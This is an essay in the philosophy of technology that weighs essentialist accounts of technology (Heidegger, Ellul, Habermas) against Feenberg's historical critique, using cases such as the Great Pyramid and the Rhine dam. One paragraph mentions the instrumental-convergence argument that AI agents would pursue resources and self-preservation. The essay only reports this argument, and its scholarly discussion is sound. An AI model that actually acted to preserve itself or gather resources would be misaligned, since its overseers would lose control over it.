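# Essentialist and historical accounts of technology and of AI risk

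## What an essentialist definition claims and how history tests it

Philosophers of technology have long disputed whether the harm a technology does comes from the nature of technology or from how that particular technology was designed. Feenberg's *Questioning Technology* (1999) gives the example of a firm that installs a new machine. The manager sees that it is more efficient, while the worker who has to run it notices that it has taken skill and initiative off the shop floor. If machinery does this by its nature, the most the worker can ask is that some kinds of work stay free of machines, but if the loss came from the design, the worker can ask for a different machine.

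Andrew Feenberg, who studied under the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, has argued for redesigning technology since *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991). He argues against the German philosophers Martin Heidegger and Jürgen Habermas, the French social theorist Jacques Ellul and the American philosopher Albert Borgmann, all of whom he calls essentialists. Some of Heidegger's defenders think the label misdescribes him.

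### Essence, contingency and conditional necessity

The essence of a kind of thing is the set of features a thing must have to be of that kind. A bridge, for example, must span a gap. A contingent feature is one a thing has but could have lacked. Steel is a contingent feature of many bridges, since builders have also used stone, rope and concrete.

Some features fit neither description. A long steel bridge in a place with hot summers and cold winters must have some way to accommodate the metal's expansion. This is not essential to bridges, since a rope bridge does without it, but an engineer who has chosen steel cannot leave it out. It is a conditional necessity, a feature required under certain conditions that need not themselves hold. People easily lose sight of those conditions. *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, an essay on Feenberg's work, describes how existing technology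 can seem so rational and necessary that people debate only its proper use and who should have access to it.

Essentialists about technology usually start from technical action, which treats things or people as means to be controlled for an end, rather than from devices. Felling a tree for timber and drawing up a rota for a night shift are both technical actions. The word "technology" is less precise, and Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, counts four main senses: artefacts, large systems that include people, a body of knowledge, and a worldview in which reality is a kind of mechanism. An essence of one of these need not be an essence of the others, so a philosopher who switches between them mid-argument can seem to have shown more than he has.

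Feenberg defines essentialism more narrowly than philosophers usually do. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, he calls a view essentialist when it "interprets a historically specific phenomenon in terms of a transhistorical conceptual construction". An essentialist takes something that belongs to one period, such as the factory or the modern bureaucracy, and explains it by features that technology supposedly has at all times. Feenberg grants that technical action must have some core of shared traits, or nobody could tell it apart from other human activity, but he objects that Heidegger and Habermas try to derive a whole theory of history from a few abstract properties.

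### Four claims that often travel together

It helps to pull apart four things that a person might mean by saying that technology has an essence.

The mildest essentialist claim is that all technologies have some traits in common. *What is Technology?* (Nightingale, 2014) defines technologies as entities that produce artificial functions. This excludes hearts, which pump blood but were not made by anyone, and garbage, which people make but don't intend to do anything. The definition covers both flint knives and power stations, and it implies nothing about modern society. Nightingale also shows that the word is recent. Samuel Johnson left "technology" out of his 1755 dictionary, and in a Cornell archive of 100,000 nineteenth-century documents the word occurs only 34 times before 1840, 31 of them in one book. A recent word can name something old, but anyone who looks for the essence of technology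 in antiquity is applying a category that people at the time did not use.

A much bolder claim is that the common traits explain modern society. In the essentialist story that *Questioning Technology* outlines, technology turns everything into functions and raw materials, practices aimed at goals replace practices that carry a human meaning, and efficiency displaces every other norm. Feenberg replies that this confuses an attitude with an object. Modern people are obsessed with efficiency, and many of their devices reflect it, but we cannot infer from this what technology was in other periods or what it could become.

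An essentialist definition may also claim that technology's traits determine the future. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* gives a version of this claim. It argues that if technique (Ellul's word for methods as well as machines) forms a single system, then learning to use a particular device well hardly matters, because each device has its meaning only within that system.

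The last claim, that nobody can alter any of this, is one that critics often attack but few people hold. The Ellul Society's account calls for a change of habits or values across the whole of society, which would make little sense if no change were possible. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in *The New Atlantis*, calls it unjust to describe Ellul as a doomsayer and finds a message of freedom and hope in his work as a whole. Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, similarly defends Heidegger as holding that the modern habit of seeing everything as a resource is our destiny but not necessarily our fate. Chatkoon, in *What Sort of Essence Has Technology?*, finds that recent essentialists generally believe both that technology is autonomous and that people can free themselves from its constraint. It is fair to question whether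 anyone can consistently hold both beliefs, but a critic who proves only that people are not helpless has not refuted most of what these writers believe.

### Determinism, and Feenberg's two questions

Readers often confuse essentialism with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism* (Hess 2015) collects the usual formulations. For the historians Leo Marx and Merritt Roe Smith, determinism is the idea that an invention takes on a life of its own once it enters society. For the political theorist Langdon Winner, its core is that changes in technology are the most important single source of change in society. Hess names two standard faults in work of this type. It gives one cause where there are several, and it treats technology as coming from outside society. Swer points out that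 hardly anyone has defended determinism in the strict sense, on which past technology and the laws of nature together allow only one future.

Someone can be a determinist about technology without being an essentialist, or the reverse. A determinist historian might think that the steam engine's size and need for coal forced factory towns into being, yet have no opinion about technology in general. An essentialist philosopher might think that technical action always treats its objects as means, but that parliaments and churches decide how far it spreads. Heidegger is an awkward case for the same reason. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, he sees the grip of technology on modern life as a symptom of a mistaken attitude towards Being that has been growing for almost 25 centuries, and machines are not the principal cause of much.

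In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture to undergraduates in Japan, Feenberg (2003) sorts theories of technology by how they answer two questions. Is technology neutral, or does it carry values? Can people decide how it develops, or does it follow laws of its own?

| | It follows its own laws | People can control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** (means are separate from ends) | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
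| **Value-laden** (means shape a way of life, ends included) | Substantivism | Critical theory |

Instrumentalism is the common-sense view that a tool serves whatever purpose its user brings to it. Feenberg's example is the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. Substantivism is the view that technology brings a way of life with it, whatever ends it serves. Feenberg compares money with religion. Money seems to fit any way of life, whereas adopting a religion means adopting one way of life and giving up others. Substantivists think technology is more like religion. Japan's Meiji era, which began in 1868, provided something like a test of these views. The state imported Western technology on the instrumentalist assumption that it would strengthen the country without changing its traditional values, but those values soon began to give way. Feenberg thinks the result is still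 in dispute, since nobody agrees on how distinctive Japan has remained. His own position, critical theory, is that technology carries values but people can choose which ones.

Essentialism does not have its own box in this scheme. Feenberg calls both Habermas and Heidegger essentialists, though Habermas treats technology as neutral so long as it keeps to its proper sphere and Heidegger denies that it is neutral. The dispute over essence is sharpest in the bottom row, where substantivists and critical theorists agree that technologies carry values but disagree about whether those values are always the same. Substantivists say they are always efficiency and power, because any technical system has these values. Feenberg answers that efficiency is more like a picture frame, which every picture in the museum has and which does not determine what the picture shows. Weapons and medicines, for example,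 can both be efficient.

### What the essence is supposed to explain

The essentialists' idea of what distinguishes modern society comes largely from the German sociologist Max Weber. He called the central process rationalisation, in which people reorganise one activity after another to get the most output from the least input, and calculation replaces custom. As this happens, technical, ethical, aesthetic and other concerns that earlier societies kept together become separate, a process called differentiation. In Feenberg's example, an arrow-maker in a traditional society may choose a stone or a feather for ritual reasons as well as for its size or sharpness, and sees this as one task. In an industrial society, an engineer designs the mechanism, someone else designs its appearance, and the law sets ethical limits from outside. Weber described rationalisation as an "iron cage", although he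 did not tie it specifically to technology. Heidegger and Habermas both adopted his hypothesis that modern and premodern societies differ in how far such domains have separated, and both looked for a deeper explanation in the nature of technical action.

### The test by periods

Feenberg's main historical objection concerns periodisation, which means dividing history into periods and explaining what distinguishes them. An essence stays the same while periods differ, so it is at least puzzling how an essence could explain the differences. The same objection can be used to test essentialist definitions in general.

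The historian first lists the traits that supposedly define technology and the features of modern society that those traits should explain, such as factories run by professional managers or the habit of putting efficiency before custom. The historian then looks for the defining traits in earlier periods.

If the traits in an essentialist definition appear in every period to much the same extent, they cannot alone explain what is distinctive of modern society. An ancient society that had these traits but was not modern would show that they are not sufficient for modernity. They may still be necessary, but something else has to account for the difference.

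If the traits instead appear only in modern technology, they describe a period. A philosopher can still speak of the essence of modern technology in particular, and Heidegger does something like this when he sets it sharply apart from craft. But anyone who does this must then explain why the period began, and the traits can't explain that because they arrived with the period. Nor can we infer from them what technology will be like in the next period.

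The remaining possibility is that the traits are present throughout history in different degrees. Habermas takes this view, holding that technical action exists in every society but stands out in a purer form in modern ones. Whatever changed the degree then explains the difference between periods. The cause might be a legal change, a new kind of firm or the pressure of war, and a historian has to identify it.

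Feenberg thinks the evidence points to a difference of degree between modern and earlier technology. He writes that people throughout history have commonly reduced objects to raw materials, made exact measurements and plans, managed other people and taken on very large projects. In his view, only the "exorbitant role" of these practices is new. He does not work through an ancient case, but one is easy to find.

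### The Great Pyramid

Workers built the Great Pyramid at Giza for King Khufu in the twenty-sixth century BCE. Each of its four sides is about 230 metres long, and their lengths differ by no more than about 20 centimetres. In 2013 a team under the French Egyptologist Pierre Tallet found papyri from Khufu's reign at Wadi al-Jarf, an ancient harbour on the Red Sea. The papyri include accounts of workers' provisions and the daily logbook of Merer, an official whose team shipped limestone from the quarries at Tura to Giza.

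This example has most of the traits that essentialists list as marks of the technical. The hillside at Tura was treated as a stock of blocks, the work was planned and measured very exactly, and an official directed other people's labour and recorded what they did. Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology, called workforces of this kind megamachines, meaning machines whose parts are people. Yet these traits were not sufficient to make Egypt an industrial society, and more than four thousand years passed before any country became one.

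A defender of essences can reasonably reply that the measuring and counting at Giza served only a king's burial and his cult. No firm applied the method to bread, then to cloth and schooling, to undersell a rival. On this view, technical action in Egypt was real but limited, and what we call modern is technical action without those limits. This is sensible for so short a description, but it is also a claim about degree, so the question becomes what removed the limits.

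Feenberg's answer is the capitalist enterprise. He argues that technical power used to come with traditional responsibilities for persons and places. The enterprise shed these, so its owners could extend technical control to the labour force and to parts of nature that custom had protected. The test shows that something besides the traits is needed, but it does not establish that this is capitalism. Feenberg also reports that neither Russian nor Chinese communism produced a fundamentally distinctive stock of devices. If the limits fell away under rival economic systems too, capitalism looks less likely to be the cause. He replies that smaller differences between societies do exist and may grow, but this is as much a hope as an argument. His better reply is that an entirely independent path of development costs too much for any modern society to take. The similarity would then be necessary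 only for countries that develop alongside others with a technical heritage already in place.

### Ellul's two levels

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul addresses the difficulty about periods by distinguishing technical operations from the technical phenomenon. A technical operation is any work that somebody does by a certain method to reach a result, such as chipping a flint or making Merer's trips down the river. The technical phenomenon appears when people stop leaving such methods to habit and tradition, examine them by reason, and look for the one best means in every field, from farming to government. Ellul holds that this search now defines all modern societies, whatever their politics.

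The technical operation is as old as humanity, so it cannot explain what is modern. The technical phenomenon, as a search that covers every field, is close to a description of the modern period. The change from one to the other still needs explaining, and Ellul attributes it to several conditions that came together in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including a growing population, a favourable economy and the loosening of old social groupings. On this point he is a better historian than the label "essentialist" suggests.

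Ellul has a harder idea, however. According to EBSCO's reference summary of his book, technique in the technological society rests on earlier technical procedures and no longer on tradition. If each method makes the next ones easier to find, then technique itself raises the degree, and the cause the historian sought outside technology is inside it. The long gap between Giza and the first factories counts against this as a complete account, though not decisively, since a self-reinforcing process can start very slowly. Societies with similar stocks of technique but different institutions would provide better evidence. If they developed in the same way even without copying or competing with one another, that would considerably strengthen Ellul's idea.

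### Water, ice and steam

An essentialist can accept everything so far, and the best defence of essences is that a constant essence can show itself differently under different conditions. Water has one constant nature, yet at ordinary pressure it freezes at 0 °C and boils at 100 °C. Nobody concludes from the difference between ice and steam that water has no essence, or that its essence explains nothing. Water has dispositions, which are standing tendencies to behave in a certain way when certain conditions hold. Technology's disposition to turn things into resources could likewise have been as real at Giza as in a modern warehouse, but have shown itself fully only when conditions allowed.

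This is correct but limited. It shows that the test can't dismiss a trait as explaining nothing just because the trait is constant. The nature of water explains why a puddle froze when a bottle of spirits beside it did not. But if the puddle froze last night and not the night before, the explanation is the temperature. A constant nature can therefore explain a difference between kinds of thing, but a difference between times, such as that between modern and premodern, has to be explained by conditions.

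The defence also makes the claim untestable unless the conditions can be identified independently of the outcome. A physicist can say beforehand at what temperature water will freeze. But if someone says that technology takes over a society "when conditions are right", and identifies the right conditions only by the takeover, no historical evidence could count against the claim. Once he names the conditions, he has a respectable claim of conditional necessity, and it then matters whether people can change those conditions. Householders cannot change the freezing point of the water in their pipes, for example, but they can insulate the pipes to help keep the water above it.

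The historical test can refute the claim that traits common to all technology are enough to explain modern society. It can also show that features a definition attributes to all technology belong to only one period. It cannot show that technologies have no common traits, or that a disposition said to appear under certain conditions is unreal. It also cannot assure factory workers that a better machine is possible, because that requires a workable design.

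Many people now make the same kind of claim about artificial intelligence (AI), that it is dangerous by nature. One argument for this is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would all pursue resources and self-preservation. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* observes that virtually every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as at some level out of control, while academic specialists mostly treat technology as shaped by society.

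## Heidegger: modern technology as a break with craft

Heidegger thinks that modern technology has an essence that earlier crafts did not share, so he does not try to explain modern society by something that technology has always been. His account goes back to four lectures that he gave to a club in Bremen on 1 December 1949, according to the editor's introduction in his *Basic Writings* (1993), and he published the finished essay in 1954. Feenberg, in *The Question Concerning Technê*, describes the essay as a condensation of thirty-five years of Heidegger's concerns, which is one reason it is so hard to follow.

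### From means and ends to revealing

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger starts from the common view that technology is a means to an end and a human activity. He calls this the instrumental and anthropological definition and agrees that it is correct, since it fits a radar station as well as a weather vane. But anyone who goes no further than this definition will think that the only problem with technology is how to master it and use it well.

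Heidegger objects that a correct statement can miss what a thing is. It is correct to describe a wedding ring as a small band of metal, but someone who knew only this would not understand why its owner was upset to lose it. The instrumental definition is similarly incomplete because it takes the idea of a means for granted. A means brings about a result, which makes it a kind of cause, so Heidegger asks what a cause is.

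Philosophers have traditionally distinguished four causes. Heidegger's example is a silver chalice for a religious rite. Its material cause is the silver, its formal cause is the shape of a chalice, its final cause is the rite and its efficient cause is the silversmith. Heidegger claims that the Greek word for a cause, *aition*, meant something to which another thing is indebted. The chalice is indebted to all four, though a modern reader will probably think that only the silversmith causes it. The smith's part is to consider the silver, the shape and the rite together and let the chalice come into view. Feenberg, in *Heidegger, Marcuse and the Critique of Technology*, compares this to the story that Michelangelo made his David by cutting away everything that wasn't David.

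Heidegger uses "revealing" to mean letting something come into view. A chalice, unlike a blossom that opens by itself, needs a smith to bring it out. *Techne*, the Greek root of "technology", was the knowledge craftsmen and artists had of how to bring out such things. Heidegger concludes that technology is a way of revealing, which we can understand as a way that things show up for people. A hill may show up as the home of a god or as a coal deposit, and people will treat it accordingly.

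The etymology proves little by itself, since a word's current meaning can differ from that of its Greek root. Heidegger anticipates a related objection, that his account fits the craftsman's workshop but not powered machinery based on modern physics. He replies that modern technology is also a way of revealing, but of a different kind.

### The Rhine as a power supply

Heidegger writes that people bring something forth in craft, whereas in modern technology they challenge nature, demanding energy from it that they can extract and store. The sails of an old windmill turn when the wind blows, but the miller does not store the wind's energy. Peasants used to sow grain and watch over its growth, whereas agriculture is now a mechanised food industry.

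Heidegger's main example is the Rhine. For hundreds of years an old wooden bridge joined its banks and left the river as it was. A hydroelectric plant instead uses the pressure of the water to turn turbines, which drive the machines that feed a network of power lines. Heidegger thinks the plant has made the river a supplier of water power. Even as a river in a landscape, he argues, the Rhine is now only a sight for tour groups sent there by the vacation industry.

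Heidegger calls things that show up in this way standing-reserve (*Bestand*), meaning a stock that is on call for further use. An airliner on the runway, though it looks like an ordinary object, matters for the transport it can provide, so every part of it has to be ready for take-off. People are treated this way too, as when managers speak of human resources or of the supply of patients for a clinic. Heidegger describes a forester who measures felled timber and walks the same paths as his grandfather did. Whether he knows it or not, the forester works to supply cellulose for paper, which goes to newspapers and magazines that supply the public with opinions. Heidegger adds that people never become mere standing-reserve, because they also take part in the ordering.

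### Why the essence is "nothing technological"

People build the power stations, but Heidegger argues that nobody decided nature should appear as a store of energy, and that people find themselves already seeing it this way. He calls this way of revealing *Gestell*, an ordinary German word for a frame or bookrack, which his translator renders as "enframing."

Heidegger says that enframing, the essence of technology, is not itself technological. Part of his point is that this essence is not another machine, just as what makes every tree a tree is not another tree in the forest. But he then drops the comparison, because what trees have in common is a genus, a general kind under which they all fall, and enframing is not a genus. If it were, every steam turbine would be an enframing, which makes no sense. Turbines belong within enframing as available stock, and engineers as the people who carry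 it out.

Heidegger wants us to hear the German word for essence, *Wesen*, as a verb. In this sense, the essence of a state is how it governs itself, develops and decays. The essence of modern technology is then how things come to show up during a certain period of history. Tabachnick, in *Heidegger's Essentialist Responses to the Challenge of Technology*, explains essence as the characteristic common to all technologies, which is the sense Heidegger rejects.

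Heidegger thinks enframing is dangerous even when the machines are safe. People could come to see everything as stock, themselves included, and lose the ability to see things any other way. He also finds hope in enframing, since anyone who recognises it as one way of revealing can begin to look for others. He suggests that art, which the Greeks also called *techne*, might help.

### Why the break happened

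Heidegger confines enframing to modern technology. This meets the test by periods, but he then has to explain why the period began. He thinks that enframing was already at work in modern physics, which began in the seventeenth century, because physicists approached nature as a system of forces that they could calculate in advance. He therefore calls physics the "herald" of enframing. He accepts that powered machinery came only in the second half of the eighteenth century, but on his view this doesn't show that modern technology began as applied science.

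This moves the beginning of the period back without explaining why it began. Heidegger writes that revealing divides into bringing-forth and challenging "suddenly and inexplicably to all thinking". A historian cannot learn from this account what removed the old limits on technical action.

Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, divides Heidegger's history of the West into at least five overlapping epochs, the last two being the early modern and the late modern. In the early modern epoch, which began with Descartes, people understood themselves as subjects who had to master a world of objects. Their effort to control everything eventually extended to themselves, and in the late-modern epoch of enframing they became one more resource. Thomson reports that Heidegger first recognised this change in the Nazis' programme of genocidal eugenics, which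 treated even human beings as objects to control.

Thomson's version does explain something, because each epoch prepares the next. It is also closer to ordinary history than Heidegger's own. Thomson says that metaphysicians do not invent an epoch's understanding of reality but pick up insights already emerging in fields such as art, economics and physics. If so, a historian can ask what in the economy produced those insights, and the answer might be the growth of the capitalist enterprise, as Feenberg thinks.

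### Feenberg's objections

Feenberg accepts much of Heidegger's account. He agrees that technical means are not neutral, and that people who constantly choose machines over every alternative also make many other choices without noticing. But he objects that Heidegger writes too abstractly to distinguish electricity from atom bombs, or farming techniques from the Holocaust.

In a passage from the Bremen lectures that Tabachnick quotes, Heidegger called motorised agriculture "in essence the same thing" as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. A defender can say that this is a claim about essence alone, and that two things with the same essence can differ morally to any degree. On that reading, the essence leaves out the difference between feeding people and murdering them, which anyone who wants to know what is dangerous about technology needs to consider.

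Feenberg also asks whether people must change their attitudes or their devices. If enframing is an attitude, people could achieve a free relation to technology without changing any power station, and he thinks a generation of environmental action has shown that changing attitudes alone is inadequate. Heidegger's defenders reply that enframing is more than an attitude, because the modern world has a technological form much as the medieval world had a religious one. Power plants are, in Feenberg's phrase, "the gothic cathedrals of our time". But if the power plants themselves have this form, we would expect Heidegger to say what a better power plant would be like. Feenberg finds an undeveloped hint of this in Heidegger's essay, since a technology that did not store up nature's powers would be preferable if storing them is the problem.

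Finally, Feenberg argues that Heidegger leaves no room for a different modern technology. Heidegger does not want to go back to the Greeks, and he thinks that actively trying to get beyond the technological era would only be more technology. That leaves waiting, and in his last interview he said that only a god can save us. Heidegger himself did little to describe a different technology, but other philosophers have used his ideas to look for one. Mahoney (2014), in *Heidegger and the Art of Technology*, uses the Greek idea of *techne*, with art as the model, to argue that technology need not aim at dominating nature.

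### Thomson's reply

Thomson answered Feenberg twice in the journal *Inquiry* in 2000. His second paper, *What's Wrong with Being a Technological Essentialist?*, separates three charges that Feenberg had treated as one, under the name of essentialism. Thomson calls them ahistoricism, substantivism and one-dimensionalism, and he reaches a different verdict on each.

Ahistoricism is the mistake of treating technology's essence as outside history. Thomson thinks Heidegger does not make this mistake, and even that Heidegger's historical idea of essence is the model for Feenberg's own. If *Wesen* is read as a verb, Thomson is right, and Heidegger does not fit Feenberg's definition of an essentialist. But Feenberg can still make a narrower objection, that Heidegger lets the essence change from one epoch to the next, yet nothing engineers or citizens do within an epoch seems to alter it. A reviewer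 of Thomson's later book *Heidegger on Ontotheology*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also finds that the label does not simply apply, but suspects that Heidegger may still not be concrete enough for Feenberg's purposes.

Thomson accepts that Heidegger is a substantivist but denies that this makes people helpless. In his first reply, he relies on a distinction between destiny and fate. Heidegger describes enframing as a destining, which starts people on a certain way of seeing things, but he insists that it is "never a fate that compels". Yet Heidegger also said that no group of statesmen, scientists or business leaders can brake or direct history in the atomic age.

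The two statements are compatible. No committee can decide what English words will mean in two hundred years, but the meanings will change because of how people speak. Heidegger likewise hoped for a new beginning in Western history that nobody could order into existence. Tabachnick points out that Heidegger once looked to the Nazis to transform people's relation to technology, which he would hardly have done if he had been resigned to it. This is a good argument against calling him a fatalist, though it doesn't justify his political judgement. It also doesn't resolve Feenberg's main worry, since Feenberg wants people to direct technology and Heidegger says they cannot. Thomson himself concedes that Feenberg is probably right that Heidegger's thought leaves no room for democratic control of technology, because Heidegger thought so little of democracy.

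One-dimensionalism is the view that all modern technologies express a single essence. Thomson agrees that Heidegger holds this view but considers it harmless, because Heidegger can hold it without rejecting all devices. Heidegger even described a motorway interchange as something that could put people in touch with the meanings of their world. His advice for living with technology was *Gelassenheit*, or releasement, which means using devices where we cannot avoid them but staying free to let go of them at any time. Feenberg at one point translates the term as "resignation and passivity", while Thomson prefers words like equanimity and letting-be.

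Thomson's example is the Amish, who may live with a new device for years before they decide whether it will build solidarity or divide them. They have accepted electric barbecues but not cars. They leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls do not interrupt their time together.

The Amish partly answer Feenberg's question about attitudes and devices, because their attitude has led them to adapt devices and change how they use them. But they can do this because they decide for themselves, while a factory worker has no such choice about the firm's machines. Thomson also admits that pacemakers and hearing aids are hard to let go of, so the criterion needs refinement. The Amish judge a device by what it does to their own religious community, a standard that they did not get from Heidegger and that many other people would not share.

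### The ontic and the ontological

Much of the disagreement rests on the distinction between ontic and ontological questions. Ontic questions are about particular things, such as whether a dam harms fish. Ontological questions are about what it is for anything to be, or how things show up for people at all. Tabachnick reports Thomson's view that Feenberg criticises Heidegger at the ontic level, when Heidegger's concern was ontological. In a passage Tabachnick quotes, Thomson allows that political struggles over particular things could open the way to an ontological change, but adds that this would take a transformation in the nature of our existence, not merely a redistribution of power.

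In his first response to Thomson, *Constructivism and technology critique* (2000), Feenberg argues that nostalgia clouds Heidegger's work and that its value lies in a partial description of everyday technical practice. He uses that description to contrast the people who control a technical system with the subordinates who have to use it. This contrast challenges the idea that each epoch has one way of revealing, because if a manager and a worker can see the same machine as differently as they do in Feenberg's factory, their epoch has at least two ways of revealing.

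Feenberg discusses the distinction in *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology* (*Inquiry*, December 2000). He finds Thomson persuasive on several points but not on this distinction, and argues that the ontic and the ontological are closely related in technology. Thomson concedes that Heidegger's judgements of particular technologies have flaws, which Feenberg thinks come from a flawed ontology.

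Heidegger's essay supports Feenberg here. Heidegger arrives at enframing through the examples of the windmill, the Rhine plant and the airliner, so he needs them to support his ontology. A defender cannot use one dam as evidence and then dismiss evidence from other dams as merely ontic. Still, a bad judgement about devices need not come from a bad ontology. Thomson mentions that Heidegger owned no television and wrote more than a hundred book-length manuscripts by hand, so he may have known little about the things he was judging. His remark about agriculture is harder to excuse this way, because he based it on what farming and the gas chambers supposedly are in essence.

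### What enframing explains about design

An essence that belongs to one epoch can explain what the designs of that epoch have in common. If people see nature as a stock of energy, we would expect them to favour devices that store it, measure it and switch it from place to place, even under different political systems. Heidegger said in the 1930s that Russia and America were metaphysically the same. This describes their politics poorly, but it is more plausible as a description of their machines, given what Feenberg concedes about communist devices.

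A rival explanation is that the two countries copied each other's machines and competed in arms. To decide between the two explanations, we would need to find societies that shared the modern way of seeing but did not compete, or that competed without sharing it. *Martin Heidegger*, the website Truth and Power's critique of Thomson's book, questions whether there is a single modern way of seeing and argues that technology attaches easily to various metaphysical programmes.

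Enframing cannot explain why people chose one modern design over another. Suppose one dam on the Rhine has a passage for salmon and another does not. Both belong to the same epoch, so the difference must come from something else, such as a law or a campaign by anglers. A follower of Heidegger could say that the passage only shows that officials now manage the salmon as stock too. That may be true, but if he would say the same about a dam with no passage, his account doesn't help anyone decide which dam to build. Feenberg's objection about electricity and atom bombs is a much graver case of the same problem.

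### What would count as evidence of a break

We can't test whether there was a break without knowing when it would have happened, and Heidegger's readers disagree about that. Tabachnick traces the process back 2,500 years to Plato. Thomson places enframing in the late-modern epoch and says Heidegger was usually careful to distinguish Greek *techne*, which lets things arrive, from enframing, which imposes on them. Heidegger's essay gives some support to both readings, since he contrasts the chalice with the power plant but also writes that challenging has its origin in bringing-forth. *Genealogies of Modern Technology*, a re-examination of the essay, concludes that it allows more than one account of modern technology's origin.

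Roman mining is a difficult case for the essay's usual contrast between craft and modern machinery, because it seems to show the modern traits much earlier. In the first century CE, miners at Las Médulas in Spain carried water through long canals to reservoirs, then released it into tunnels to collapse whole hillsides and extract their gold. This looks very much like challenging the earth to yield ore, using stored energy. Pliny the Elder, who described the method, wrote that the miners looked on as victors over nature, so they seem to have had the modern attitude as well.

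Heidegger could reply, as a defender of essences could about Giza, that the Romans treated only some things this way, but that reply again makes the break a matter of degree. A gradual spread can still end in a sudden change. Thomson compares Heidegger's epochs to a punctuated equilibrium, in which long stable periods alternate with rapid change. We would have evidence for such a change if people in many unrelated areas of life, such as farming, medicine and schooling, began to treat things as resources within a few decades of each other. We would also have to rule out a common social cause, such as the spread of markets or the demands of a war.

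Heidegger's claim about physics is easier to test, because it implies an order of events. If physics was the herald of enframing, people should have begun to see nature as a calculable stock before they reorganised their economy around it. But English landlords were already evicting tenants to make room for sheep when Thomas More complained about it in 1516, a century before the new physics. Heidegger could date the start of enframing even earlier, since he says the herald's origin is unknown. But if he may move the date back whenever someone finds an earlier example, the historical record can neither refute his claim nor support it.

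## Habermas and Marcuse: one technical rationality or several

Herbert Marcuse was Heidegger's assistant before he became a critic of industrial society. *Between Reason and Experience* (2008), an essay on the two men, argues that most readers have underestimated how much Marcuse's critique of technology owes to Heidegger. Heidegger could not say why the modern way of seeing things began. Marcuse, who was also a Marxist, blamed class society, which people could abolish. He thought a free society could have a different technology and even a different science. Jürgen Habermas replied in 1968 that human beings can have only one kind of technology, and that critics should worry about how far it reaches.

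### Marcuse against Weber

Weber treated the rationality of the modern economy as purely formal, and so compatible with any end. In *Industrialisierung und Kapitalismus*, a paper for the 1964 German sociologists' congress at Heidelberg, Marcuse argued that this apparently neutral idea contained the interests of a particular society. In his view, the purposes of those in charge already shape how machinery is built, so people do not first invent a neutral technology and only then use it to dominate others.

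Feenberg's *Marcuse or Habermas* (1996) explains the point using efficiency. Efficiency is the ratio of outputs to inputs, whether in a capitalist firm, a communist state or an Amazonian tribe. But to calculate it, someone has to decide what counts as an input, an output or waste, and who may supply the inputs and receive the outputs. If the law lets one tannery empty its vats into the river for free and makes another clean the water first, the first is more efficient on its own books, even though both calculate efficiency the same way.

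Marcuse similarly objected that Weber called capitalist management rational without qualification, even though it is rational only where workers do not own their tools. Weavers who owned their looms in common would have less reason to pay an overseer to watch them.

These arguments support the modest conclusion that every technology in use reflects some society's priorities. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) Marcuse went much further. He wrote that in a world at peace science would remain rational but would arrive at essentially different concepts of nature and establish essentially different facts. Technology would develop nature's own potential, and people would treat nature as another subject rather than as raw material. Feenberg suggests illustrating the difference with two architects, Ludwig Mies van der Rohe, whose buildings display technical power, and Frank Lloyd Wright, who tried to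 fit buildings and people into their surroundings.

Marcuse never made it entirely clear which of these conclusions he was defending. In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, Feenberg finds two sources for Marcuse's critique. From Marx, Marcuse took the view that technical progress could benefit everyone once it was free of capitalism. But he also wrote at times as if technical reason were inherently suited to domination, in which case abolishing capitalism would not be enough to end it.

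### Work, interaction and the human body

Habermas (1968), in *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"* ("Technology and Science as 'Ideology'"), agreed with Marcuse that people can use technical necessity as an excuse for political power. But he argued that we can make the bolder claim, that modern science is one historical project among others, only if we can conceive of at least one alternative to it, and that a new science would have to include some definition of a new technology.

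Habermas doubted that anyone could meet these conditions, drawing on the German anthropologist Arnold Gehlen. Gehlen argued that human beings have transferred the functions of their bodies to devices, one after another. Tools first strengthened and replaced the hands and legs. Machines then replaced muscle as a source of energy, instruments took over functions of the eyes, ears and skin, and finally other devices took over functions of the brain. Habermas could not see how people would give up our technology for a different kind as long as they have the bodies they have and must live by work. He thought that if technology is anyone's project, it is the project of the whole human species rather than of one class or period.

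The order of Gehlen's stages is only rough, since merchants used the abacus long before anyone built a steam engine. Habermas says only that technical history looks as if the species had proceeded in this way. His argument doesn't need the exact order, but it does need the claim that devices take over functions of human action. That claim is plausible, but we can infer little about design from it. For example, a sedan chair and a bicycle both save their users from walking, even though the sedan chair needs two other people to carry it.

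Habermas's more important argument depends on a distinction between work and interaction. Work is action that aims at success, either by following technical rules or by choosing the best strategy. Interaction is action guided by norms that at least two people understand and accept. Habermas points out that breaking the two kinds of rule has different consequences. A baker who forgets the yeast gets flat bread, whatever anyone thinks of her. A baker who sells underweight loaves may make excellent bread, and gets into trouble only because other people hold her to a norm.

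Habermas then applies this argument to Marcuse's hope that people could meet nature as another subject. He finds the idea strangely attractive, and allows that people might try to communicate with animals, plants and even stones. But such communication would be a form of interaction, and it could not replace what technology does for us. He therefore thinks Marcuse has described an alternative to technical action rather than an alternative technology.

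Feenberg thinks this criticism is unfair, and says that Marcuse "does not recommend chatting with nature". For Marcuse, treating nature as a subject meant recognising that things have potential of their own and designing with that in mind. *Between Reason and Experience* traces this view to Marcuse's reading of Hegel, where he found the idea that a thing's essence is the highest realisation of what it could become. For instance, a forester who lets a wood regenerate from its own seed still wants timber and acts to get it. If this is what Marcuse meant, Habermas has not refuted it. But the forester can manage with the botany we already have, so it is no longer obvious why Marcuse would want a new science.

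### The same action in every period

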